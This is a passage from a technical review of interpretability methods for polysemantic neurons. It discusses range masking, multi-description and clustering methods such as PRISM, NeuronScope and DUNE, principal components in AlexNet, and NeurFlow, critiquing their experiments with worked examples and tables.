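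Even a 25 per cent overlap may be too much for the ranges to work well. If the scale runs from 0 (perfect separation) to 100 per cent (no separation), a 25 per cent overlap corresponds to two equal-width Gaussians about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The range for one class would then include 81 per cent of the other class's activations. Haider and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method cannot fully separate a neuron's concepts because the distributions still partly overlap.

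A follow-up from the same group measured separation in Gemma-2-2B, another language model. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score each neuron by how much its activation distributions differ across $k$ classes:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution for class $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 0 if all the classes have the same distribution and 1 if none of them overlap. Averaged over a layer's neurons, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 on five datasets. For comparison, two equal-width Gaussians one standard deviation apart would score 0.40. The gap that matches a given score depends on the number of classes, but AG-News's score of 0.37 still points to typical gaps of roughly one standard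 deviation. These averages cover all the neurons in the layer, and Haider and colleagues found that the neurons ranked highest for a class separated it better than the other neurons did.

### Erasing a class

The main evidence for NeuronLens comes from erasure, an attempt to make the model fail on one class while it still recognises the others. The usual method, whole-neuron masking, sets the salient neurons to zero on every text. Range masking sets a salient neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the target class's range:

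$$h_j(x) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mu - 2.5\sigma \le h_j(x) \le \mu + 2.5\sigma \\ h_j(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on text $x$. Haider and colleagues masked half of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2, which they had obtained or fine-tuned for each task, and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, which classified texts from a few examples in its prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

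| Model and dataset | Whole neurons, target | Whole neurons, others | Range, target | Range, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | +1.2 | −26.1 | +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 | +1.3 | −27.9 | +1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
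| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Range masking works best in GPT-2, where accuracy on the target class falls almost to zero and the other classes lose little. In Llama, it does less damage than whole-neuron masking, but the other classes still lose about half of their accuracy or more, so it would be hard to say that it erases only one concept. In BERT, the two methods have almost the same effect on accuracy, but range masking preserves the model's confidence better. On Emotions, the average probability BERT gives to the right answer on the other classes falls by 7 points with range masking, compared with 27 with whole-neuron masking.

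Range masking also harms Llama's general language ability less than whole-neuron masking does. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 7.0 before masking. With the neurons and ranges chosen for AG-News, it rose to 8.0 under range masking and 12.8 under whole-neuron masking. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama's score stayed at about 53 per cent under range masking and fell to 51 per cent under whole-neuron masking.

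Despite these averages, range masking does worse than whole-neuron masking in some cases. When the target in GPT-2 was AG-News's science and technology class, the other classes lost 8.0 points of accuracy under range masking and 2.4 under whole-neuron masking. Their average confidence fell by 51 points under range masking and 4 under whole-neuron masking. Range masking also reduced the target class's accuracy slightly less, so it was worse on every measure. As in La Rosa's masking test, some of the damage may come from unusual combinations of activations. In Llama, the two methods barely differ on IMDB, a film review dataset with two classes. When one sentiment was masked, the other lost between 27 and 52 points with either method.

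The choice of layer matters even more. The main experiments mask the last layer before the output, which Haider and colleagues chose after trying all 12 layers of GPT-2 on Emotions with 20 per cent of neurons masked. Averaging their results over the six emotions gives these falls in accuracy, in percentage points:

| GPT-2 layer | Whole neurons, target | Whole neurons, others | Range, target | Range, others |
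|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 84 | 51 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 | 77 | 38 | 38 |
| 9 | 51 | 44 | 57 | 44 |
| 10 | 43 | 14 | 53 | 23 |
| 11 | 51 | 25 | 52 | 23 |
| 12 | 57 | 6 | 57 | 5 |

In layers 3 and 6, range masking harms the other emotions at least as much as the target. In layer 10, it harms them more than whole-neuron masking does, though it also removes more of the target. Layer 12 is the only layer where either method removes one emotion without much harm to the rest, and the two methods perform almost equally there. The main experiments, like CLIP-Dissect's test on the last layer of ResNet50, are therefore weak evidence about neurons in the middle of a network.

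### Whether the range matters or the number of changes

Range masking changes fewer activations than whole-neuron masking, which would usually do less harm regardless of what the ranges represent. This could explain much of its advantage. When half of the 768 neurons in a GPT-2 layer are masked, whole-neuron masking zeroes all 384 on any text. Range masking zeroes about 379 of them on a text from the target class, so the two methods are bound to do similar damage to the target. On a text from another class, range masking zeroes about 266 if that class's mean activation is two standard deviations from the target's in every neuron, and about 118 if it is three away.

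One fair control would be to zero, for each text from another class, as many of the selected neurons as range masking does, but choose them at random. If accuracy held up equally well, the benefit of range masking would come from making fewer changes. If range masking did better, it would matter which activations the ranges leave alone. Haider and colleagues do not report such a control.

The ranges must contain some information about the classes, since range masking could not harm the other classes less than the target class if every class had the same distribution in every neuron. But a little information in each neuron can have a large effect across hundreds of them. With a distance of one standard deviation between two classes, range masking would leave about 5 of GPT-2's 384 selected neurons active on a target text and about 26 on a text from the other class. The model might be able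 to use that difference, even though each neuron's range contains 93 per cent of the other class's activations. Masking 30 to 50 per cent of a layer therefore tests the ranges as a group and gives little evidence that any one neuron's range belongs to one concept.

Haider and colleagues varied the width of the masked range in GPT-2 on AG-News. As they widened it from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations either side of the mean, accuracy on the target class fell from 90 to 61 per cent, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 95 to 93. Widening it further to 4.5 lowered accuracy on the target by less than 2 more points, but lowered accuracy on the others to 88 per cent. This makes 2.5 a sensible setting. But one would expect the same pattern wherever the other classes' activations lie further from the target's mean, because a range of 2.4 standard deviations already covers nearly all the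 target's activations and anything wider mostly affects the other classes.

Gentler interventions allow a somewhat fairer comparison. On DBPedia-14 in Llama, Haider and colleagues multiplied activations by a fixed fraction instead of zeroing them. They also tried "adaptive dampening", which multiplies an activation inside the range by

$$a(x) = 0.5 \times \frac{|x - \mu|}{2.5\sigma}$$

so that it removes an activation at the class mean entirely and halves one at either end of the range. Averaged over the 14 classes, all three versions cost the target about 70 points of accuracy. The other classes lost 32 points when the reduction applied to whole neurons, 23 when it applied only inside the range, and 19 with adaptive dampening. The advantage of using ranges therefore survives when the damage to the target is equal, though this comparison doesn't equalise the number of changes either.

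It also shows how much the results depend on the strength of the intervention. Reducing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the other classes by 32 points, about half the 66-point drop when range masking zeroed activations. But it suppressed the target class less, leaving about 30 per cent accuracy, whereas zeroing left almost none.

### Finer concepts and a rival intervention

The classes in these datasets are few and broad, and a neuron that separates sports from business may still respond to many narrower concepts. Haider and colleagues therefore tried such concepts in Llama, using 500 passages for each. They tested whether masking could stop the model from predicting a particular pronoun, bracket, punctuation mark or verb form without affecting its predictions of similar ones.

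Range masking did better here than in the main Llama experiments. Masking whole neurons for "they" lowered accuracy by 50 points on that word and 40 on the other pronouns, while range masking lowered it by 61 and 9. For "has", whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy by 33 points on the word and 36 on the other verb forms, while range masking lowered it by 45 and 4. There were exceptions, such as the full stop, where accuracy fell 83 points under whole-neuron masking but only 66 under range masking.

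These results answer part of the objection about coarse classes. But each concept is still a word or symbol that the model is about to produce, so these concepts resemble the output neurons that O'Mahony and colleagues studied. The results don't show whether a range can pick out a concept that the model uses to reach its answer, such as irony or a person's nationality.

Haider and colleagues also compared range masking with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state to push the model away from a concept. They applied both in Llama's layer 14. For range masking, they used all of the layer's neurons and a narrower range of one standard deviation either side of the mean. Steering failed on AG-News's first class, which lost 3 points, compared with 95 under range masking. When steering targeted the second and fourth classes, the target lost 98 points and the other classes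 lost 1 and 3 respectively, while under range masking the other classes lost 34 and 39. Range masking raised perplexity less for all four classes. For some concepts, then, one direction through the whole layer gives more precise control than a separate range for every neuron.

### Replacing the range with a probability

The range treats every activation inside it in the same way, including those that are more typical of another class. Fereidouni and colleagues correct this by asking how likely it is that a given activation came from the target class. If $f_i(x)$ is the density of activation $x$ among texts of class $i$, that probability for class $c$ is

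$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x)}$$

Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, multiplies the activation by $1 - \pi_c(x)$ if the activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the class mean, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the activations for a target class and another class have equal spread, with means two standard deviations apart. An activation at the other class's mean lies inside the target's range, so range masking would set it to zero. But it is about seven times as likely to occur in the other class, which makes $\pi_c(x)$ about 0.12, so the new method keeps 88 per cent of it. Halfway between the two means, where the activation is equally likely in either class, the method keeps half. In the paper's comparison with range masking, adaptive dampening and other methods, the new method raised perplexity least and erased the target about as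 well as the best of the others.

The probability also comes closer to what a definition of a neuron's concept should provide, because it shows which concept a given activation is evidence for. But it assumes that all the classes are equally common. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of texts, just as snow appeared in 1 per cent of the images given to the noisy detector, $\pi_c(x)$ would greatly overstate how often the activation indicates that concept. The denominator also sums over only the labelled classes, so if a neuron responds to something unlabelled, the method attributes those activations to whichever labelled class has the most similar values.

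## Several concepts among the strongest inputs

A one-word label can leave out a concept for two reasons. First, the neuron's strongest inputs may show several concepts when the label names only one. Allowing more descriptions per neuron helps with this. Second, the missing concept may activate the neuron too weakly to reach the top-k set. More descriptions of the same inputs won't help then, so researchers have to examine inputs that activate the neuron less strongly.

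Clustered Compositional Explanations, weighted sums and NeuronLens all allow more than one concept and cover activations well below the strongest. Several other recent methods also allow more than one concept but use only inputs at or near the top of the activation range. For the invented snow-and-dog neuron, the 40 strongest images (the top 0.4 per cent) all show snow. With $k$ at 40 or below, no clustering method can find dogs, and one that always returns five clusters would divide the snow pictures into five groups.

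### Five descriptions per neuron

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron of a language model five descriptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and rank them by the neuron's mean activation. Take 1,000 excerpts at even steps from the 99th to the 100th percentile.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, and divide the vectors into five clusters with K-means.
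3. From each cluster, show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, with the most active words marked, and have it write a short description of what they share.

One example is neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, meaning it seemed to respond to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

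To measure how polysemantic a neuron is, Kopf and colleagues average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs of its five descriptions. A high "polysemanticity score" therefore means that the neuron looks less polysemantic, despite the score's name. In most of the models they studied, a neuron's descriptions are clearly more alike than five descriptions drawn at random from other neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are often hardly more alike than random ones, which could mean that the model's neurons are very polysemantic or that many of the descriptions are wrong.

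A second pair of scores tests the descriptions. Gemini writes ten texts that contain the described concept, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these texts and on 1,000 control texts. The AUC is the probability that a concept text activates the neuron more than a control text, so chance level is 0.5. The mean activation difference is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, in standard deviations of its activations on the control texts. The table gives AUC first and the mean activation difference second, both averaged over about 60 neurons or features per model.

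| Model | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 / 2.98 | 0.65 / 1.24 | 0.64 / 1.19 (GPT-Explain) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 / 1.24 | 0.52 / 0.09 | 0.55 / 0.70 (Output-Centric) |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 / 6.01 | 0.51 / 1.31 | 0.57 / 2.09 (Output-Centric) |
| Gemma 2, sparse autoencoder features | 0.54 / 5.26 | 0.43 / 2.98 | 0.58 / 12.24 (Output-Centric) |

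GPT-Explain is the GPT-4 method of Bills and colleagues. Output-Centric also uses a neuron's effect on the model's output. Both give only one description per neuron, so comparing them with the best of five descriptions is unfair.

Two randomised controls on GPT-2 XL show how unfair it is to compare the best of five descriptions with a single one. When Kopf and colleagues built the clusters from random sentences, the best of five descriptions still reached an AUC of 0.68 and a mean difference of 1.44. When they gave each neuron descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five reached 0.65 and 1.35, although the average was only 0.52 on both measures. The best of five irrelevant descriptions thus scores as well as GPT-Explain's single real description.

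PRISM's 0.85 is well above both controls, so it usually finds at least one thing a GPT-2 XL neuron responds to. The evidence that it finds five is much weaker. If all five concepts were real, all five descriptions should score well, but their average only matches GPT-Explain's. For Llama, the average is barely above chance, so errors in the descriptions are a likely reason for their low similarity.

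### Splitting the explanation

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about a neuron instead of the texts that activate it. GPT-4o first reads the excerpts with the highest activations and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue. It then splits these into single conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when" or similar. An embedding model turns the conditions into vectors. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, then finds dense groups among them.

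The condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a description, which GPT-4o rewrites for up to five rounds. Each round, it generates eight candidates, and the one with the best simulation score is kept.

Liu and colleagues tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The average simulation score in a layer was between 0.33 and 0.60 before rewriting, which raised it by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer.

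These figures compare NeuronScope only with a version of itself that skips the rewriting, so they test whether rewriting helps, not whether several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. Some of the gain may also come from picking the best of up to 40 candidates, unless the final scores use texts that were not used to pick it.

The examples also give reason to doubt the counts. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, an earlier method gives one description: names of American cities, mostly connected with a university or other institution. NeuronScope gives three: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and town names in general. Each description roughly includes the one before it, so the three describe one concept at different levels of breadth.

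An early description can also be missing from the final set. The first explanation of neuron 8893 in the same layer was about calculation, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. They cover plus signs, code comments, and unfinished or faulty code, and they overlap considerably.

### Testing the clusters against chance

K-means will divide a neuron's top inputs into as many clusters as the user specifies, even if the neuron responds to only one thing. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) therefore ask whether a neuron's clusters are better than chance. They take the 50 image patches that activate a channel most, turn them into vectors with CLIP, and try two to five clusters. They keep the number with the highest silhouette score, which is high when patches lie much closer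 to their own cluster than to the next nearest.

The index combines three measurements:

- $S$ is the silhouette score.
- $Q$ measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- $D$ measures how much better each cluster's best-matching phrase fits than the second-best, averaged over the clusters.

For each measurement, Gupta and Kumar compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over 20 randomised versions of the data. For $S$, the calibrated value is

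$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S-\mu}{s}$$

and likewise for $Q$ and $D$. The index is the product $\hat S \hat Q \hat D$. A result at the level of chance gives 0.5 for each factor and 0.125 for the product.

In ResNet-50, the index separated real channels from randomised ones with an AUC of 0.987 in layer 4 and 0.940 in layer 3. Scores were also higher overall in layer 4, where the patches for most high-scoring channels formed two or three clusters. In channel 1680, for example, 54 per cent of the patches show column-like structures and the rest show foliage.

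As described in the paper, the baseline for $S$ has a serious problem. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data by rotating all 50 vectors together. This leaves every distance between the vectors unchanged, so the clusters and their silhouette score should stay the same, apart from small differences caused by K-means starting at random points. Real and randomised channels should then be almost impossible to tell apart by $\hat S$. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat S$ alone separates the layer 4 channels perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. They explain this by saying that rotations destroy the geometric structure, although they say elsewhere that rotations preserve distances. A sounder baseline would draw vectors from a single cloud with the same overall spread.

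$\hat Q$ and $\hat D$ don't have this problem, and separately they reach 0.934 and 0.874 in layer 4. But neither requires the clusters to show unrelated things. A neuron that responds to all dogs could have one cluster of poodles and one of terriers, which would match the class labels very well. $D$ compares phrases only within each cluster, so two clusters could even share the same best phrase.

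Gupta and Kumar also tested the clusters by intervention for ten high-scoring channels. When they replaced the patch that activated a channel most in an image with another patch from the same cluster, the activation rose by an average of 0.15 relative to the channel's typical range. It fell when the new patch came from the channel's other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real causes of the activation. The fall is odd, though, because both clusters come from the channel's 50 strongest patches, and a channel that responds to two concepts should respond to either. Perhaps a patch from the other cluster fits badly with the rest of the image, in which case the test partly measures how well patches match their surroundings.

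### Splitting the neuron

PRISM and the Polysemanticity Index group inputs by how similar their embeddings are in a separate model. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) group them by which neurons in the preceding layer caused the activation. They assume that if a neuron responds to both dogs and violins, the two signals will arrive mostly through different upstream neurons.

Before any non-linear function, a neuron's activation is $\sum_j W_j q_j + b$, where $q_j$ is the activation of upstream neuron $j$, $W_j$ is the weight of its connection and $b$ is a constant. Upstream neuron $j$ therefore contributes exactly $W_j q_j$. The method uses these contributions as follows:

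1. Collect the $k$ strongest activations of the neuron over all image tokens (the pieces into which a vision transformer divides an image).
2. List the upstream contributions to each one, and scale every list to the same length so that only the pattern matters.
3. Cluster the lists with HDBSCAN.
4. Replace the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If an upstream neuron matters clearly more to some clusters than to the rest, divide its weight among those clusters' subunits. Otherwise, divide it equally among all of them.

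The subunits' weights always add up to the original weights, and the method divides $b$ in the same way. The subunits' activations therefore add up to the original activation on every input, so the network's output doesn't change. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, usually reconstruct a layer's activations with some error.

Splitting the weights also produces subunits that respond to inputs outside the top-k set. Suppose the invented neuron's top-k set includes both snow and dog pictures, which activate it through different upstream neurons. The dog subunit would then respond to any dog picture, including one that activates the whole neuron at only 1. But if the top-k set contained only snow, there would be no dog cluster and therefore no dog subunit.

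Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2, a vision transformer, using about eight subunits per neuron. In the table, coherence is the similarity, as a percentage, among the 100 images that activate a unit most. Correlation is Oikarinen and Weng's simulation score, which covers the whole activation range, calculated with a single concept per unit. Accuracy is how well the network classifies images.

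| Units | Coherence | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 0.10 | 84.3% |
| Neurons split at random | 35.7 | 0.13 | – |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 0.33 | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 84.3% |

Splitting at random barely helps, so the improvement comes from the upstream patterns, not just from having more units. The correlation more than triples, which suggests the subunits are easier to describe even below their strongest activations. But the correlation is still only 0.34, so one concept leaves most of a typical subunit's variation unexplained.

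The subunits are also useful for controlling a model's output. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from a model's captions without losing the other objects. When they suppressed whole neurons strongly enough to remove the target from 55 per cent of captions, only 41 per cent of the other objects remained. Suppressing DUNE's subunits removed 54 per cent of targets and kept 67 per cent of the other objects. The nearest setting of the Matching Pursuit autoencoder removed 53 per cent of targets and kept 60 per cent of the other objects.

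The results for language models are less encouraging. In one test on Gemma 3 270M, a judge model had to pick out the one passage in five that did not activate a given neuron or subunit. It was right 20.3 per cent of the time for the original neurons and 20.8 per cent for the subunits, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the activating passages had to reach at least 75 per cent of the subunit's maximum, the judge's score for subunits rose to 38.3 per cent. At least on this test, the subunits have a recognisable meaning near the top of their range but hardly any meaning at lower activations.

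### How the settings determine the number of concepts

None of these methods directly counts the concepts in a neuron. PRISM always returns five descriptions, and Kopf and colleagues leave other numbers of clusters to future work. The Polysemanticity Index always finds between two and five clusters.

HDBSCAN sets the number of clusters automatically, but the result depends on the settings. For the same layer of DINOv2, DUNE produced an average of 4.0 subunits per neuron with $k$ at 60,000 and 8 with $k$ at 400,000. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised this to 11.4. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the number of features in the autoencoders they were comparing. In Gemma 3 270M they obtained about 26 subunits per neuron, whereas NeuronScope found between two and three concepts per neuron in Gemma-2-2B. The models differ, but the smaller one is unlikely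 to have ten times as many concepts per neuron.

The number of inputs matters as much as the number of clusters. Gupta and Kumar ranked channels by their index with different values of $k$ and compared each ranking with the one for $k = 50$. The rank correlation was only 0.21 at $k = 10$ and 0.42 at $k = 40$, even though the top 40 patches make up four-fifths of the top 50.

The methods' cutoffs would select quite different mixtures from the invented neuron's 10,000 images. DUNE's set is much larger than the phrase "top-k" suggests. Bağcı and colleagues sample two tokens from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, so DUNE's 60,000 to 400,000 tokens are the strongest 2.3 to 15.6 per cent of those sampled.

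| Cutoff | Snow | Dogs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 (Polysemanticity Index) | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Top 1% (PRISM) | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Top 2.3% (DUNE, $k$ = 60,000) | 40 | 190 | 0 |
| Top 15.6% (DUNE, $k$ = 400,000) | 40 | 600 | 920 |

All the methods with a stated cutoff would include some dogs here, but only because snow is rare. If the probing dataset had 12,500 images in the same proportions, the top 50 would all show snow. If snow appeared in 1 per cent of the images or more, PRISM would also miss all the dogs. A neuron whose strongest concept is common can therefore look as if it has only one concept, even if it responds to others at moderate strengths. This is one reason these counts are not comparable with the 85 per cent of neurons that La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco judged polysemantic over all activation ranges.

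### Reasons for staying near the top

Bağcı and colleagues expect a polysemantic neuron's concepts to appear among the image regions that activate it most, and say a larger $k$ may capture more of them. They cite earlier methods that started from similar sets. Liu and colleagues describe a neuron's behaviour using only its high-activation texts, which excludes concepts that activate it less strongly. Gupta and Kumar treat the patches that activate a neuron most strongly as the features it has learned to detect, but acknowledge that their index may miss polysemanticity at moderate activations.

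Only Kopf and colleagues tested how descriptions change with the part of the activation distribution the excerpts come from. They ran PRISM on GPT-2 XL with excerpts from each quarter of the distribution. The best description had an average AUC of 0.69 for the lowest quarter, 0.74 for the next, and 0.85 for the top quarter. They conclude that stronger activations lead to better descriptions.

However, the top quarter did exactly as well as the top 1 per cent, so the result gives no reason to stop at 1 per cent. It doesn't fully support a wider range either, because Gemini receives only the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, and many of those may still come from near the top.

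The low scores for the weaker quarters are also partly a product of the test, in which a description scores well only if texts written from it activate the neuron more than control texts do. If a description captured the lowest quarter perfectly, and the control texts had the same distribution of activations as the corpus, its texts would activate the neuron more than a control text only 12.5 per cent of the time, for an AUC of 0.125. The real descriptions of that quarter averaged 0.53, so they were probably not accurate, but accurate ones would have scored even lower. A fairer test would count how often texts written from a description produce activations within the quarter it came from.

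## Concepts carried by many neurons together

The methods described so far are mostly meant to describe one neuron better, by examining a wider range of its activations or assigning it more concepts. Even a perfect description of every neuron in a layer could miss a concept if the network represents it by the relative activations of several neurons.

### Two neurons that both follow brightness

Suppose a probing dataset has 1,000 pictures of snow, 1,000 of dogs and 8,000 with neither. Two neurons' activations rise with a picture's brightness $b$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in all three groups. Snow adds 1 to the first neuron's activation, and a dog adds 1 to the second's.

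| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | $b + 1$ | $b$ | 1 |
| Dog | $b$ | $b + 1$ | −1 |
| Neither | $b$ | $b$ | 0 |

The difference between the two activations identifies every picture correctly. A neuron in the next layer can compute this difference with a weight of 1 on the first neuron and −1 on the second.

Either neuron alone is almost useless for telling snow from dogs. Someone who sees only neuron 1's activation can correctly guess whether a picture shows snow or a dog about 57 per cent of the time. The 15 pictures that activate neuron 1 most are very bright, and only about four of them show snow.

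Looking at the whole activation range doesn't help much either. NeuronLens would give snow a range of 3.5 to 18.5 on neuron 1, which also includes 98 per cent of the dog pictures. If "brightness" is in the vocabulary, a weighted sum reaches a correlation of 0.995 using that concept alone. Oikarinen and Weng's search would then stop, because adding "snow" could raise the correlation by at most 0.005. "Brightness" accurately describes both neurons, but together they also carry the concepts of snow and dogs.

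Real layers are less extreme, but language models seem to reuse many neurons for different concepts. Haider and colleagues compared the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for positive film reviews with the 30 per cent most active for negative ones. More than 60 per cent of the neurons on each list were also on the other, twice the overlap expected by chance. Some of these neurons may simply be active on any review. To tell the two kinds of review apart, the model has to rely on how active the shared neurons are, on the neurons that are not shared, or on both.

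### Principal components in AlexNet

If a concept lies in a combination of neurons, researchers can describe the combination instead of the individual neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tried this on AlexNet with principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which the layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction along which they vary most at right angles to the earlier components. A component usually gives some weight to every neuron in the layer.

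To show what a neuron or component responds to, Dey and colleagues choose points along it from its lowest value to its highest. For each point, they find image patches whose activations across the whole layer are closest to it. The resulting row of pictures covers the whole range, while a top-k set would show only one end.

In a user study measuring interpretability, each of 22 participants saw two versions of such a row, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. In every layer of AlexNet, participants did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The gap was widest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

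This test may favour components for a reason unrelated to meaning. The method picks patches by their distance from a point in the layer's full activation space, and a single neuron contributes little to that distance, far less than a leading component. Moving along one neuron's range may therefore barely change which patches are closest, so its row of pictures would have no clear order even if the neuron responded to one concept. Choosing patches only by their value on the neuron or component would remove this difference, but the other activations would then vary freely.

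One of the two measures Dey and colleagues used is the share of a layer's variance that a given number of neurons or components explains. In the first fully connected layer, explaining 80 per cent of the variance takes 42 components but 2,782 neurons.

The principal components were bound to do at least as well as the neurons, because no set of 42 directions can explain more variance than the first 42 components. But they would have no advantage if the neurons varied independently and by the same amount. A gap this large means that the neurons' activations rise and fall together a great deal, so describing them one at a time involves a lot of repetition.

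Variance is a poor guide to how many concepts an explanation covers. In the two-neuron example, the first principal component is brightness, which explains 99.4 per cent of the variance. The second is the difference between the neurons, which carries both snow and dogs. A researcher who kept only enough components to explain 99 per cent of the variance would lose both concepts.

The second measure of completeness is ablation. Dey and colleagues removed neurons or components in order of variance and recorded how AlexNet's accuracy fell. In most layers, accuracy fell further when they removed components than when they removed neurons. This is better evidence that the components matter to the network, but the two ablations remove different amounts of variance. In the first fully connected layer, the first 42 components account for 80 per cent of the variance, while the first 42 neurons probably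 account for only 1 or 2 per cent. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount of variance each time.

Dey and colleagues conclude that neurons are a poor basis for explaining networks like AlexNet. This seems to contradict Bau and colleagues' finding that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet removed most of its concept detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* also tested partial rotations and found that the larger the rotation, the fewer detectors remained. Full rotations had a similar effect on versions of AlexNet trained on two other datasets.

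The two results are compatible, because neurons can be better than random directions and worse than principal components. The two teams also measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted the labelled concepts that matched the strongest activations, whereas Dey and colleagues asked whether people could see an orderly change across the range. A component that tracks brightness would show an orderly change but add almost nothing to the count of concepts. Running Network Dissection on the principal components would give a more direct comparison.

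### NeurFlow's groups of neurons

NeurFlow keeps the original neurons but groups those that seem to share a concept. The starting point is each neuron's core concept neurons, which Cao and colleagues define with a formula. Let $V_a$ be the top-k set of neuron $a$, and let $V_a^S$ be its top-k set after the removal of a set $S$ of upstream neurons. The core concept neurons are the set of at most $\tau$ upstream neurons that leaves as little as possible of the original top-k set:

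$$S_a := \underset{|S| \le \tau}{\arg\min}\ |V_a^S \cap V_a|$$

The method finds these neurons approximately, by attribution, and then groups them in four steps:

1. Split each core neuron's top-k patches into clusters of similar patches, called semantic groups. Two patches count as similar if they produce similar average activations across the channels of a layer.
2. Represent each semantic group by the average of those activations.
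3. Cluster the semantic groups of all the core neurons together. Two neurons belong to the same group if a semantic group from each falls in the same cluster.
4. Define the group's concept as all the patches in that cluster, and have GPT-4o describe what they share.

A polysemantic neuron can therefore belong to several groups, one for each kind of patch in its top-k set.

For each of 50 target neurons, Cao and colleagues compared the core set with 100 random sets of the same size. The core set nearly always changed the target's top-k set more, and in the few exceptions the difference was negligible. They also compared their attribution scores with a simpler ranking by the size of the connecting weights. In ResNet50, with $k$ at 50, the neurons chosen by attribution replaced about four more patches than those chosen by weight. In GoogLeNet they replaced fewer than one more, so the weights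 alone do nearly as well there.

The core neurons also matter for the network's predictions. In one of GoogLeNet's last layers, masking them reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The groups have a practical use in finding out why a network makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues examined images that ResNet50 wrongly classified as "bee". One late layer had three groups, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. To measure how strongly an image $v$ activates a group $G$, they use

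$$M(v, G) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{s \in G} \log \left|\frac{\phi_s(v)}{\max \phi_s}\right|\right)$$

where $\phi_s(v)$ is the activation of neuron $s$ and $\max \phi_s$ is its highest activation in the dataset. This is the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each as a fraction of its maximum, so a single neuron near zero makes the whole score low. Most of the misclassified images scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers masked those groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons changed very little.

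This score uses activations of any strength, which improves on using only the strongest inputs. But a group's members and meaning still depend entirely on top-k sets. Suppose the snow-and-dog neuron's top-k set shows only snow, and one upstream neuron causes its response to dogs. Removing the upstream neuron would leave that top-k set unchanged, so NeurFlow would not identify the upstream neuron as a core neuron. The snow-and-dog neuron also could not join a group for dogs.

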